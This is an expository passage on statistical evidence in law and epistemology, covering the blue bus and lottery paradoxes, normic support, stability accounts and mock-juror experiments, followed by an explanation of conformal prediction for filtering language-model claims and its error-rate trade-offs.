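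Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should care whether a mistaken verdict would need an explanation, since the verdict does as much harm either way. Gardiner answers that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if all it can say afterwards is "you win some you lose some". Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, gives a more practical answer. When a witness accuses an innocent person, cross-examination may uncover whatever went wrong, such as a bribe. When the evidence is a market share, nothing went wrong that cross-examination could uncover, so the defendant has to find new evidence. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently, but the contrast isn't perfectly sharp. Blue Bus could show that its buses were involved in only 10% of last year's accidents. Di Bello counts this as new evidence, but it also looks like a way to attack the inference from market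 share.

### Statistics that call for an explanation

Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, argues that statistics sometimes give normic support, although Smith's examples may suggest that they never do. In one of his examples, climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle. The bark beetle's exception needs an explanation. But if you picked an insect at random and got one of the unthreatened 2%, there would be nothing to explain. So a winning ticket may need no explanation because the draw is random, not because the evidence is statistical.

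Blome-Tillmann then describes a court case. Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, attended a bullfight where only 300 of the 1,000 spectators had paid. Activists left flyers claiming responsibility for the gatecrashing. Surveys show that 86% of people aged 20 to 25 disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with a background in the social sciences or humanities. If Luis gatecrashed, his presence is easy to explain. If he paid, it needs a special explanation, perhaps that his sister was one of the bullfighters. The figures therefore seem to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed. They also make the claim probable, but a court still shouldn't find against him.

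One reply is that Luis had some reason for being there either way. A protest is just the easiest reason to think of, and an explanation can be harder to find without being more needed. Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, takes this reply seriously and changes the example. Luis now belongs to a family who have sent someone to protest at almost every bullfight for fifteen years. Security staff know the whole family by sight and nearly always turn them away, and the relatives then nearly always gatecrash. Nobody has seen Luis at a bullfight before, but photographs show that he was at this one. If he paid, we need an explanation of how he got past the staff, such as an unusually clever disguise. Silva concludes that the evidence does normically support the claim against Luis, but that a court shouldn't hold him liable because of what his relatives do.

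Smith proposed normic support only as a necessary condition, so neither example strictly refutes him. But the examples suggest that a lack of normic support can't be the whole reason for distrusting statistics in court. The fault in the family's case may not lie in the evidence at all. Judging a man by his relatives may be unfair even when they are a good guide to what he did, and a theory of evidence needn't explain that unfairness.

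Silva thinks a better theory of evidence can explain it, and starts with a case where statistics about a person seem to be perfectly good evidence. You have seen your mother lock her car thousands of times, so you conclude that she locked it today. If she didn't, there must be some reason, such as being in a hurry. Your evidence tells you about one of her dispositions. Silva calls a disposition goal-directed if having it is part of working properly, as toasting bread is for a toaster and acting on one's choices is for a person. A lottery machine also has a disposition not to pick number 12, since it hardly ever does, but it isn't malfunctioning when 12 comes up, so this disposition isn't goal-directed.

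Under Silva's revised standard, normic support must come from knowledge of goal-directed dispositions. We have no such knowledge about Luis, since we know only that children tend to take on their parents' views, and we have none about any particular prisoner in the yard. Eyewitness testimony meets the standard because people are disposed to recognise what they see, and video meets it because cameras are disposed to record accurately.

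This may be too permissive. Suppose a watch disappears from a boutique whose only visitors that day were Jack, who has a long record of stealing from boutiques, and Jane, who is honest. Silva accepts that the evidence gives goal-directed normic support to Jack's guilt, and relies on the rules of admissibility to protect him, since they often exclude evidence of a defendant's character. But many people would distrust a verdict against Jack for much the same reason they distrust one against Luis, and Silva has to explain the two reactions differently.

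### DNA database matches

A cold hit occurs when the police run DNA from a crime scene through a database and find a match with someone they had no other reason to suspect. Courts have upheld convictions in which a cold hit was the only evidence of who committed the crime. In *State v. Toomes*, a rape case from Tennessee, the probability that a random person would match was between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 185 billion. Still, an innocent defendant could happen to have the same DNA profile as the culprit. Smith thinks this coincidence would need no special explanation, so a cold hit alone doesn't normally support a guilty verdict.

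Di Bello replies that the same reasoning would exclude nearly all the evidence that identifies defendants:

1. A cold hit fails because the defendant and the culprit could share a DNA profile by coincidence.
2. They could also share fingerprints by coincidence, since nobody has shown scientifically that fingerprints are unique.
3. They could look alike by coincidence, in a way that an eyewitness can't detect.
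4. So if a cold hit fails, a conviction that depends on a fingerprint or an eyewitness identification should fail too.

This is a serious problem for Smith, because he wanted to make sense of how courts already treat evidence, and they accept eyewitnesses.

Smith agrees about fingerprints. In 2004 four FBI experts verified a match between a print from the Madrid bombings and Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. The authorities held him for two weeks, until the Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched.

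Smith argues that eyewitnesses vary too much for Di Bello's reasoning to cover them all. A bystander may only be able to say that an attacker was a slim white man with shoulder-length brown hair and a thin moustache. Other men fit that description, and Smith accepts that it isn't enough. But suppose a woman is having dinner with her brother when he attacks another diner. She could be lying or deluded, but she can't have mistaken a stranger for her brother by pure chance.

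In *People v. Collins* (1968), a witness to a robbery described a blonde white woman with a ponytail and a black man with a beard and moustache in a yellow car. A mathematics instructor put the probability that a random couple would fit this description at 1 in 12 million, and a jury convicted a couple who did. The appeal court reversed the conviction, partly because the instructor's figures were guesswork. It added that even if they were right, there might be a 40% chance that another couple in the area also fitted. The rarity of a description, like that of a DNA profile, isn't the probability that a matching defendant is innocent.

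Most eyewitnesses recognise a stranger but can't say exactly how. Smith treats their identifications as ordinary testimony, which needs an explanation if it is false. The witness might have lied, something might have impaired her perception or memory, or she might have had inadequate grounds. But if "the laboratory relied on a profile that another man shared" doesn't explain a mistake, it is hard to see why "she relied on a resemblance that another man shared" should. Smith would answer that jurors can inspect the laboratory's grounds and see that they leave room for coincidence, whereas they have to take the witness on trust. This has the odd result that her testimony can lose its normic support when she explains her grounds.

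Di Bello would prefer to count a coincidental match as an explanation. "It just so happened that a red bus did it" only repeats that the bus was red, but a shared profile explains how the evidence came to point to the wrong person. On this view, cold hits, fingerprints and eyewitnesses can all give normic support, while market shares still can't. If coincidence weren't an explanation, an unexamined match could, paradoxically, have normic support because a laboratory mix-up might explain a mistake, and then lose it when the prosecution ruled out a mix-up.

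Smith mentions a weaker standard that would also allow cold hits, which requires only a high probability that a mistake would have a special explanation. This leads back to the paradox. Suppose an innocent person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching through laboratory error and a 1 in 10 million chance of matching by coincidence. If a matching defendant is innocent, there is about a 99% chance that an error explains the match. If the laboratory eliminated its errors, a match would make his guilt more probable, but it would no longer meet the standard, because only coincidence could explain a false match.

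### Relevant alternatives

According to relevant-alternatives theories, a person knows a claim when her evidence rules out every relevant possibility in which the claim is false. Gardiner's *The Reasonable and the Relevant* adapts this idea to legal standards of proof. A natural way to make a standard stricter is to count more remote possibilities as relevant. Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* presents the approach as a rival to measuring the strength of evidence by numerical probability.

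Blome-Tillmann adopts David Lewis's account, on which your evidence rules out a possibility if you wouldn't have that evidence in it. The winning numbers in the newspaper rule out every possibility in which you won and the newspaper got the numbers right. They don't rule out a win combined with a misprint, but we normally treat that as irrelevant. The odds don't rule out any possibility in which you won, because they would be the same whichever ticket won. Similarly, the fact that 99 of the 100 prisoners attacked the guard doesn't rule out that this prisoner is the one who didn't. If a winning ticket and an innocent prisoner are relevant possibilities, the evidence is insufficient in both cases, however good the odds.

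The explanation then depends on what makes a possibility relevant. Günther discusses Lewis's suggestion that a possibility is relevant if a rational person gives it enough credence, and that less credence is enough when a mistake would be disastrous. This works quite well for the prisoners, since a 1% chance of convicting an innocent man of murder may be too much to ignore. But it gives the wrong result for lotteries. A win for one ticket in 20 million is far less probable than a misprint, so on Lewis's suggestion the win should be easier to ignore.

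Lewis himself used resemblance to explain lottery cases. He thought we can never ignore what actually happened, or anything that resembles it in a salient way. Some ticket did win, and a world where yours won instead is just like ours in the ways that seem to matter. The same reasoning applies to the prisoners, one of whom really is innocent. If your newspaper printed the numbers correctly, there was no actual misprint in it for a possible one to resemble. But some newspaper somewhere has surely misprinted a lottery result, and Lewis would need to explain why that resemblance doesn't count.

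Smith's distinction between active and passive doubts suggests another rule, that a possibility is always relevant if it needs no special explanation. This gives the usual verdicts on the ticket and the prisoners, but it would make the relevant-alternatives approach depend on normality and bring in the dispute about DNA. We could also leave relevance to the court's judgment, as lawyers often seem to do when they argue about whether a doubt is reasonable. That is realistic, but makes it hard to say in advance how the approach applies to a new kind of evidence.

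### Stability

Günther's stability account needs a rule about relevance too, since the prisoner's guilt fails its test only when the court treats each prisoner's innocence as a separate possibility. Suppose instead that the only evidence is a witness's testimony that she saw Prisoner 1 join the attack, which makes his guilt 99% likely. Günther thinks the court should then consider just two possibilities, that she is right and that she is wrong. Nothing consistent with his guilt could then lower its probability, so the court may believe her.

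But a ticket holder could also consider just two possibilities, that she has won and that she has lost, and her belief that she has lost would then be stable. Günther replies, in effect, that every ticket has the same odds, so we should consider each one separately. In his view, evidence is purely statistical when it makes all the possibilities equally probable.

Julia Staffel objects that some statistics are uneven. Suppose exactly one of four people gatecrashed a football match, and the proportions of gatecrashers in the sections where they sat make the probabilities that each did it .6, .3, .09 and .01. The belief that the first person did it is stable, because .6 is more than the other three put together. Günther accepts that a civil court may believe this, and counts the figures as individualized evidence because they distinguish between the suspects. This is a large concession, since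 most people would probably call the figures naked statistics.

Staffel also imagines that the court thinks about the toss of a fair coin. The .6 divides into .3 for "the first person did it and the coin landed heads" and .3 for "the first person did it and the coin landed tails". If the court learned that the first of these conjunctions was false, the probability that the first person did it would fall to .3/.7, or about .43. So merely considering the coin makes the belief unstable. Günther answers that a sensible court ignores irrelevant possibilities. This is plausible, but someone must then decide what is relevant before the court can use the mathematics to settle a case.

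DNA matches do better on this account than the statistical evidence in the prisoners case. Suppose the court considers one possibility for each person who could have left the sample. If the match makes it more than 50% likely that the defendant left it, the belief that he did is stable. The table compares the accounts, treating the DNA match as a cold hit with no other evidence of identity. "Yes" means the evidence passes the account's test.

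| Account | Ticket (odds only) | Newspaper | Blue bus (market share) | Eyewitness | DNA match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a civil case | Yes, in a civil case | Yes, if guilt is probable enough |
| Sensitivity | No | Yes | No | Usually | Yes, if the defendant left the sample |
| Normic support (Smith) | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless she relies only on a description | No |
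| Normic support (Di Bello) | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relevant alternatives | No, if a win is relevant | Yes, if a misprint is irrelevant | No, if a red bus is relevant | Yes, if her being wrong is irrelevant | Yes, if coincidence and error are irrelevant |
| Stability (Günther) | No, if each ticket is a separate possibility | Yes | No, if each bus is a separate possibility | Yes | Yes, if each person is a separate possibility |

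## Experiments on how people judge statistical evidence

Philosophers test these accounts mostly against their own judgments about tickets, buses and prisoners, and they often assume that everyone else judges the same way. Hawthorne's evidence for this included the motto of the New York State lottery, "Hey, you never know". Researchers have since asked people directly, usually by having them read a short story and say whether somebody in it knows something or whether a company should pay.

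### Knowledge and justification in lotteries

Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2018), in *Lottery judgments*, surveyed native English speakers who do paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. (Smith is Martin Smith, who proposed the theory of normic support.) In the first survey, 269 people read about Harry, who believes that his lottery ticket has lost. In one story he has missed the news and knows only that his ticket had one chance in 14 million of winning. In another he has watched the news, and none of his numbers came up. When Harry had only the odds, 83% thought his belief was justified, compared with 96% when he had seen the news. Of those who thought his belief was justified, 44% were totally confident that it was when he had only the odds, compared with 85% when he had seen the news.

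The second survey, of 168 people, also asked whether Harry *knows* that his ticket has lost. He never heard the result. In most versions he had only the odds to go on, but in one he had also read that the mafia had rigged the lottery. The survey told participants that the ticket had lost. They judged his belief justified in 90% of their answers, but said he knew in only 19%. Asking the two questions one after the other may have encouraged people to look for a difference, but the first survey asked only about justification and got a similar result.

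Longer odds made almost no difference to whether participants said Harry knew he had lost. The share who said so was 14% when his chance of winning was 1 in 10,000 and 17% when it was 1 in 10⁸⁰. Over the same range, the share who thought he was justified in believing he had lost rose from 82% to 97%. This supports Williamson's claim that selling more tickets doesn't help someone know they have lost, at least as a description of how people judge. The experiment didn't test short odds, and Ebert and colleagues regret not having tried a lottery with, say, a one in five chance of winning.

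Ebert and Smith had expected a different result because their students tended to change their minds when they heard extreme odds, and to say that one could know after all. The surveys found no such tendency, so Ebert and Smith now think they unintentionally influenced the students.

The results about justification challenge Smith's view that the odds don't justify Harry's belief. Jonathan Sutton, who shares this view, suggested that people are confusing "the ticket has lost" with "the ticket has probably lost". To test this, Ebert and colleagues gave some participants a version in which Harry believes that the ticket is very likely to have lost and Jennifer believes that it has lost. Participants judged Harry first, which should have made the distinction obvious. Yet 82% of them thought that Jennifer's belief was justified on the odds alone, compared with 84% of people who hadn't seen the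 contrast. Sutton's explanation therefore looks doubtful, though Smith could still say that "justified" in ordinary English means something like "reasonable", which is a weaker standard than his.

### Why people deny knowledge

Turri and Friedman (2013) ran five online experiments to find out why people deny knowledge in lottery cases, and reported them in *Winners and losers in the folk epistemology of lotteries*. In four of the experiments, they assigned participants to different stories at random. In the smallest, everyone read the same story. The character's belief was true in every story.

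| Participants | The character's belief and her reason for it | Said she knows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Lois turns down a ticket at a shop because she isn't going to buy "a losing lottery ticket" | 9% |
| 143 | Ellen's ticket lost: it had a 1 in 10 million chance | 20% |
| | Ellen's ticket lost: a newscaster read out another number, with a 1 in 10 million chance of misreporting it | 66% |
| | Ellen's ticket lost: a newscaster read out another number | 80% |
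| 133 | Ellen's ticket lost: it had a 1 in 10 million chance | 27% |
| | Ellen's ticket lost: the mafia rigged the draw, leaving outsiders a 1 in 10 million chance | 14% |
| | Ellen's ticket lost: a newscaster read out another number | 89% |
| 242 | A banknote's serial number won't win the lottery: this is 99.999999% certain | 50% |
| | The serial number isn't Barack Obama's phone number: this is 99.999999% certain | 63% |
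| 200 | A serial number won't win the lottery: it is as likely to win as to be Brad Pitt's phone number | 35% |
| | The serial number isn't Brad Pitt's phone number: it is as likely to be his as to win the lottery | 49% |

People seem to deny knowledge for some reason other than thinking the belief is unjustified, since 80% of those who read about Lois said she was justified. Ebert and colleagues doubt that any philosopher accepted this explanation in quite the form that Turri and Friedman tested.

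Noticing a chance of error is also not enough to make people deny that someone knows. In the 143-person experiment, 88% of those who read only about the odds said there was some chance that Ellen's ticket had won, as did 90% of those who read about the newscaster's 1 in 10 million chance of a mistake. Yet the second group was more than three times as likely to say that she knew it had lost. DeRose used his example of a basketball fan to make the same point against Cohen. The comparison isn't perfect, because the newscast adds to the evidence from the odds and so makes Ellen much less likely to be wrong. But much longer odds made almost no difference in Ebert and colleagues' survey, so her lower chance of error probably doesn't explain a gap of 46 percentage points.

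Gilbert Harman's view suggests that statistics fail to give knowledge when nothing connects them to an explanation of the fact, which is close to Thomson's account of individualized evidence. The mafia story supplies such a connection, since the rigging helps explain why Ellen lost, but it didn't make people more willing to say that she knew. Later results with similar stories are more favourable to Harman. In 2015 Friedman and Turri found that 35% of people attributed knowledge when the mafia had rigged the lottery and 14% when the story gave only the odds, while Ebert and colleagues found 24% and 16%. Even so, most people denied knowledge in every version.

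Turri and Friedman suggest that "you never know" is partly a stock response to lotteries. If so, people should be more willing to attribute knowledge when the same odds concern something else, such as a phone number, and they were. If this is right, the motto that Hawthorne cited may be part of why people make the judgment. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Both differences were about 13 or 14 points and only just statistically significant on one-sided tests. Turri and Friedman also acknowledge that their suggestion doesn't explain why so many people attributed knowledge about the lottery when the number came from a banknote.

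The phone number case is a problem for DeRose too. If the serial number had been Obama's phone number, the character would still have believed that it wasn't. Her belief is therefore insensitive, but 63% of participants said that she knew.

Hawthorne's explanation was that people reason from one ticket to all the others and see that they can't know that every ticket will lose. Turri (2016), in *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, complains that Hawthorne offered no evidence that anybody reasons this way. The surveys give some reason to doubt Hawthorne's explanation, because most participants denied that Harry knew even though his raffle had "at most one winning ticket" and so, like the billionaire's lottery, might have had none. However, they may have assumed that somebody would win.

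### Figures about a group and figures about one item

Turri also tested whether the way a story presents the odds affects people's judgements about knowledge. He gave 103 Americans a story about Janice, who wants to find out whether her lottery ticket is a loser. Some read that, according to her research, 99% of all lottery tickets lose. Others read that a statistical analysis of her numbers shows that "her specific numbers are 99% likely to lose". On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, agreement that Janice knows her ticket is a loser averaged 3.24 in the first group and 4.62 in the second. Both groups put the probability that her ticket was a loser at about 98% on average.

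In a fair lottery these two figures hardly differ. The figure about Janice's ticket is inferred from the figure about all tickets by a statistical syllogism. If people attribute knowledge only when they read the figure about Janice's ticket, they may be responding to the wording rather than to a difference in the evidence. They may also have assumed, reasonably, that someone who analyses particular numbers has learned something about them.

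Turri also asked whether Janice *should say* that her ticket is a loser. When she had only the figure for all tickets, the average answer was roughly neutral, at 3.84. Turri's results therefore give less support to philosophers' judgment that the ticket holder shouldn't flatly say she has lost than to their judgment that she doesn't know it. When Janice had the figure about her own ticket, the average rose to 5.06.

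Across the ticket and beret stories, participants who agreed that the claim was true, and that Janice should make it, also tended to agree that she knew it. Turri thinks this somewhat supports the idea that people deny knowledge because they doubt that the ticket has lost. But attributing much doubt to people who put the probability at 98% is odd. Agreeing that "It's true that Janice's lottery ticket is a loser" is close to flatly asserting it, and perhaps participants were reluctant to do so for the same reason that a ticket holder is.

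### Mock jurors and the blue bus

The psychologist Gary Wells tested the blue-bus case on mock jurors in 1992. They read that a bus had killed a woman's dog, and that she was colour-blind and couldn't tell whether the bus was blue or grey. One group read that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the traffic on the road, and about 8% of them found the company liable. Another group read that a weigh-station attendant, whose records were right 80% of the time, had recorded a blue bus shortly before the accident, and about 67% of them found the company liable. Both groups thought it about 80% likely that a blue bus had killed the dog. Psychologists call this difference in verdicts, despite similar probability judgments, the Wells effect.

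*The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes a similar result that Wells got without changing the kind of witness. An official compared tyre tracks from the scene with all ten of each company's buses. In one version, the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones, and fewer than 20% of the jurors found the blue bus company liable. In the other, the official used a method that is right 80% of the time and said he believed that a blue bus had killed the dog. Nearly 70% of the jurors then found the company liable.

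Wells proposed that evidence influences a verdict only if what really happened affects whether the evidence is true. If a grey bus killed the dog, the official's belief is false, but the tracks still match 80% of the blue buses. Wells's proposal is close to the sensitivity test, which Enoch and colleagues later used to explain the same reluctance.

Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, proposed instead that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent. In one version of their case, the tracks fully matched eight blue buses and two grey ones. In another, the tracks partly matched one blue bus and one grey bus, with an 80% chance that the blue one was responsible. Jurors again put the probability at about 80% in both versions, but 25% found the company liable after the full matches and 47% after the partial ones. They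 also said that a grey bus hitting the dog was easier to imagine in the full-match version. Turri's distinction fits these results too, since only the partial match gives a probability for a particular bus.

An older experiment by Dale Miller and colleagues, which Niedermeier also describes, shows that how easily people can imagine an outcome can affect their judgment even when the odds stay the same. A child who likes only chocolate chip cookies promises to take a cookie from a jar without looking, and comes back with a chocolate chip one. People were more suspicious that he had peeked when the jar held 1 chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones than when it held 10 and 190.

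Niedermeier then tried to make innocence easier to imagine in the bus case. He gave 72 psychology students the partial-match story, and told about half of them beforehand that a second vehicle can drive over a scene and appear to be responsible. Of the students given this information, 24% found the company liable, compared with 39% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The information also lowered the students' estimates of the probability that a blue bus was responsible, from about 70% to 62%, so it did more than help them imagine another story. Niedermeier concedes that the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

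*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reports that Niedermeier and colleagues found jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion about the bus as readily as a human witness's, so the effect isn't simply a preference for human testimony. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 2012 that jurors who rejected the claim tended to agree that it's unfair to blame the company without proof that its bus hit the dog. This suggests that some of them may object to the verdict on moral grounds, whatever they think of the evidence.

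The reluctance also weakens as the probability of liability rises. Ebert and colleagues report a 1996 study by Edward Wright and others in which 30% of mock jurors found a company liable on statistics that made its liability 80% likely, and 63% did when the figure was 99.9%. So jurors' verdicts respond to the odds, as judgments about justification do, while judgments about knowledge hardly change. This makes it harder to explain ordinary reactions to the blue bus by saying that a court must know who was responsible. But the lotteries in Ebert and colleagues' survey covered a narrower range of probabilities, since losing was always at least 99.99% likely, and knowledge judgments might also change over a wider range.

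In *Knowledge Central*, Turri, Friedman and Keefner asked people about both knowledge and verdicts. In one of their experiments, which Turri summarises, a taxi destroys Gary's rose garden and he sues the Blue Cab Company. In one version, a video analysis shows that 80% of the cabs on the road were blue; in the other, it shows that "the cab was 80% likely to be a Blue Cab". People were less willing in the first version to say that the jurors knew a blue cab had done it and that they should rule against the company. The two judgments can change together, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other.

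### Whether common judgments are correct

Ross writes that psychologists have "empirically vindicated" philosophers' judgments about cases like the blue bus, while Tripp calls the same pattern a "grave error in judgment". The experiments can't settle which of them is right. The jurors gave the probability correctly, so they made a mistake only if the law requires a verdict whenever liability is more likely than not. The court in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* required "actual belief" instead.

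Tripp's own experiment, with 152 students, shows how easily this question can get into the instructions. She told participants that a preponderance of the evidence means that "more than 50% of the evidence" favours one side, and tested them on this definition. But that isn't the same as a probability above one half. A participant who hears a single statistic and considers it hardly any evidence could reject the claim without contradicting the definition or their own 80% probability estimate.

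Hill and Schechter already accept that people tend to deny knowledge in lottery cases and regard the tendency as a mistake, so a large majority denying knowledge also can't refute them. But the surveys mean that they have to explain away a judgment that non-philosophers share. Smith likewise has to explain away the common judgment that Harry's belief is justified.

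## How conformal prediction guarantees an error rate

In the drug example, the developer relied on a procedure that errs at most 1% of the time. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can support a figure like this. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the mathematics in a 2005 book, and AI researchers have since adapted it to language models. The methods use a model's record on cases with known answers to decide how much of its output to keep. They work with any model, however inaccurate, because they don't depend on improving it.

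### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a model reads a question about two drugs and gives a probability to each of three labels, "safe", "caution" and "dangerous". The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the data and set aside *n* other cases with known correct labels. These are the calibration set.
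2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the correct label fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores. The threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means "round up".
4. For a new question, work out the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

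With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of .10, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × .90 = 90. If that score is .80, the system keeps every label with a probability of at least .20. When the model assigns .70 to "safe", .22 to "caution" and .08 to "dangerous", the prediction set contains "safe" and "caution". When it assigns .97 to "safe", only "safe" remains, and the system could print an unqualified "Yes".

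Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct label with a probability of at least .90. A useless model can meet this guarantee by producing sets that contain all three labels. The .90 applies to sets of all sizes taken together, so other methods are needed to bound the error rate among questions that get a single label.

### Why the bound holds

The proof needs only one fact about ranks:

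1. The new case also has a correct label, though nobody knows it yet, and so it has a score for that label. Together with the calibration scores, that makes 100 scores.
2. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Without ties, each rank has a probability of 1/100.
3. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which means that it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100.
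4. The probability of that is 90/100.

In general, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1), where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Rounding up adds less than one to *k*, so for continuous scores, which have no ties,

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

Ties can only make the set more likely to contain the correct label, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not.

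The formula also shows how many calibration cases a guarantee requires. For an error rate of 1%, the minimum is 99. With only 98, the threshold would be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the system has to keep every label.

In the proof, the new question is much like a ticket in a fair lottery. The proof uses only the fact that the question belongs with the other 99, and ten of the hundred ranks are bad. In effect, the guarantee supplies a mathematically secure first premise for a statistical syllogism.

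### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable if reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are too, although they aren't independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. The model must also not have trained on the calibration cases. Otherwise it would tend to do better on them than on the new question, and the new question's score would be more likely to rank near the top.

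The assumption fails if new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions, as they might if a developer calibrated a system on doctors' questions and then released it to patients. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, created such a difference by calibrating a system on easier medical questions and testing it on harder ones. They aimed for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but in three groups of answers the rates were 68%, 65% and 77%. After they estimated how the two sets of questions differed and resampled the calibration cases to match the harder set, the rates were 76%, 84% and 75%. This correction requires some knowledge of the new questions, and a developer can't establish from the calibration set alone that future questions will resemble it.

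Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed probability is an average over calibration sets and new questions, so it is not guaranteed for any particular question.

### From labels to claims

A language model writes free text instead of choosing from three labels, so there is no short list of possible answers to keep or drop. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto suggested removing doubtful claims from an answer until what is left is probably all correct. Noh and colleagues explain the method, which has four steps:

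1. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score. One way is to ask a model how likely the claim is to be true, and another is to count how often it recurs when the model answers the same question again.
2. Have a judge, human or machine, label every claim in the calibration answers as correct or incorrect.
3. Score each calibration answer by its most confident mistake, which is the highest confidence of any incorrect claim in it.
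4. Take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these scores as the threshold. In a new answer, keep only the claims whose confidence is above it.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) defines an answer's score equivalently, as the lowest threshold at which all the surviving claims are correct. An incorrect claim survives in a new answer only if the highest confidence among that answer's incorrect claims is above the threshold, and by the same argument about ranks, the probability of this is at most α.

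In an example from Noh and colleagues, a model compares the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam. Two of the 21 claims in its answer count as false: that amitriptyline is not used for anxiety disorders, and that confusion is not a typical side effect of the drugs. If the model's confidence in these two claims were .70 and .85, the answer's score would be .85, and any lower threshold would keep a false claim.

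The guarantee covers all the remaining claims in an answer together, so it already accounts for how small risks add up within that answer. The problem that these accumulating risks posed for closure arises again when someone relies on many answers, because the guarantee covers each answer separately.

A guarantee that covers all the claims in an answer together is harder to meet when the answer is long. If each of 27 claims is independently 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are is about 76%, so a system that aims for 95% has to drop some claims even though nearly all of them are true.

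*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) describes a version in which the system finally merges the surviving claims into one paragraph for the user. Unless someone adds the guarantee to the text, the user reads flat statements with no "probably". The bound covers only the list of claims, and a model could introduce a new mistake when it rewrites the list as a paragraph.

### Empty answers

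If the filter removes every claim, the answer counts as a success because no incorrect claim remains. A system that deleted everything it wrote would therefore have an error rate of zero. The error rate means little without retention (the share of claims that survive) and the share of questions that still get an answer.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, report all of these for systems that can search Wikipedia up to three times before they answer. One of their tests used GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions for testing AI systems, with a target of 95%. Per 100 questions, the results were roughly these:

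| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with every claim supported | 65 | 15 |
| An answer with an unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| No claims left | 0 | 83 |

The filtered system succeeded on 98 questions out of 100 by the official count, but 83 of these successes were blank answers. About 11% of the non-blank answers contained an unsupported claim, more than twice the 5% that a user might expect from the target. The guarantee still holds because it counts blank answers as successes.

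The filter's usefulness depends on the payoffs for wrong answers and for not answering. With the earlier made-up payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know", and if every fully supported answer is as good as a complete one, the unfiltered system scores about −247 per 100 questions, the filtered one about 40, and a system that never answers 50.

The filter left more on the easier trivia questions in TriviaQA, where 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers kept at least one claim at the same target. Rehman and Yeh used only 60 questions from each set and split them into calibration and test cases in 100 different ways, so the exact figures could easily change with new questions. But their earlier study, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), found the same pattern with other search methods. At a target of 95%, between 95.8%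 and 97.2% of answers had no unsupported claims, but only 10% to 51% had any claims left.

An answer can also be nearly empty. In a word problem from *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Ada uses 12 units of electricity a day at $1.50 a unit and plans to add a device that uses 2 more. The problem asks how much her weekly bill will rise. The right answer is $21, but the model also multiplied by 24 hours and got $1,512. Its first step, that Ada uses 12 units a day, was correct. A filter that left only this step would succeed, although the step just repeats a fact from the question.

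### Keeping more of the answer

Mohri and Hashimoto's rule scores an answer only by the false claim to which the model assigns the highest confidence. If the model assigns very high confidence to a false claim in more than a few calibration answers, the threshold rises and the filter removes many true claims from every new answer.

Noh and colleagues try to avoid this by considering the claims together. They ask three language models how likely each claim is to be true and take a weighted average. The basic idea is to sort the claims from most to least probable and multiply the probabilities in order, stopping before the product falls below the threshold. For claims with probabilities of .99, .98, .95 and .60, the products are .99, .97, .92 and .55, so a threshold of .90 keeps the first three claims. The threshold still comes from calibration, so the guarantee holds even if the models' probabilities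 are inaccurate, though more accurate ones let the method keep more claims.

Noh and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 answers from each of three datasets, using 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. At a target of 90%, it kept 50% of the claims in answers to medical questions and 25% of those in short biographies. On the same answers, Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 2% and 1%. Both methods reached 90% on both datasets, so a user could not tell from their error rates that one kept much more of each answer than the other.

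The 1% and 2% figures may make the original rule look worse than it is. Rehman and Yeh also score an answer by its most confident mistake, but they measure confidence by how well a claim matches the retrieved text. They kept between 11% and 43% of claims at the stricter target of 95%, so the choice of confidence score clearly matters a lot. Noh and colleagues tested their own rule with the older method's confidence scores, and their rule still kept the most claims.

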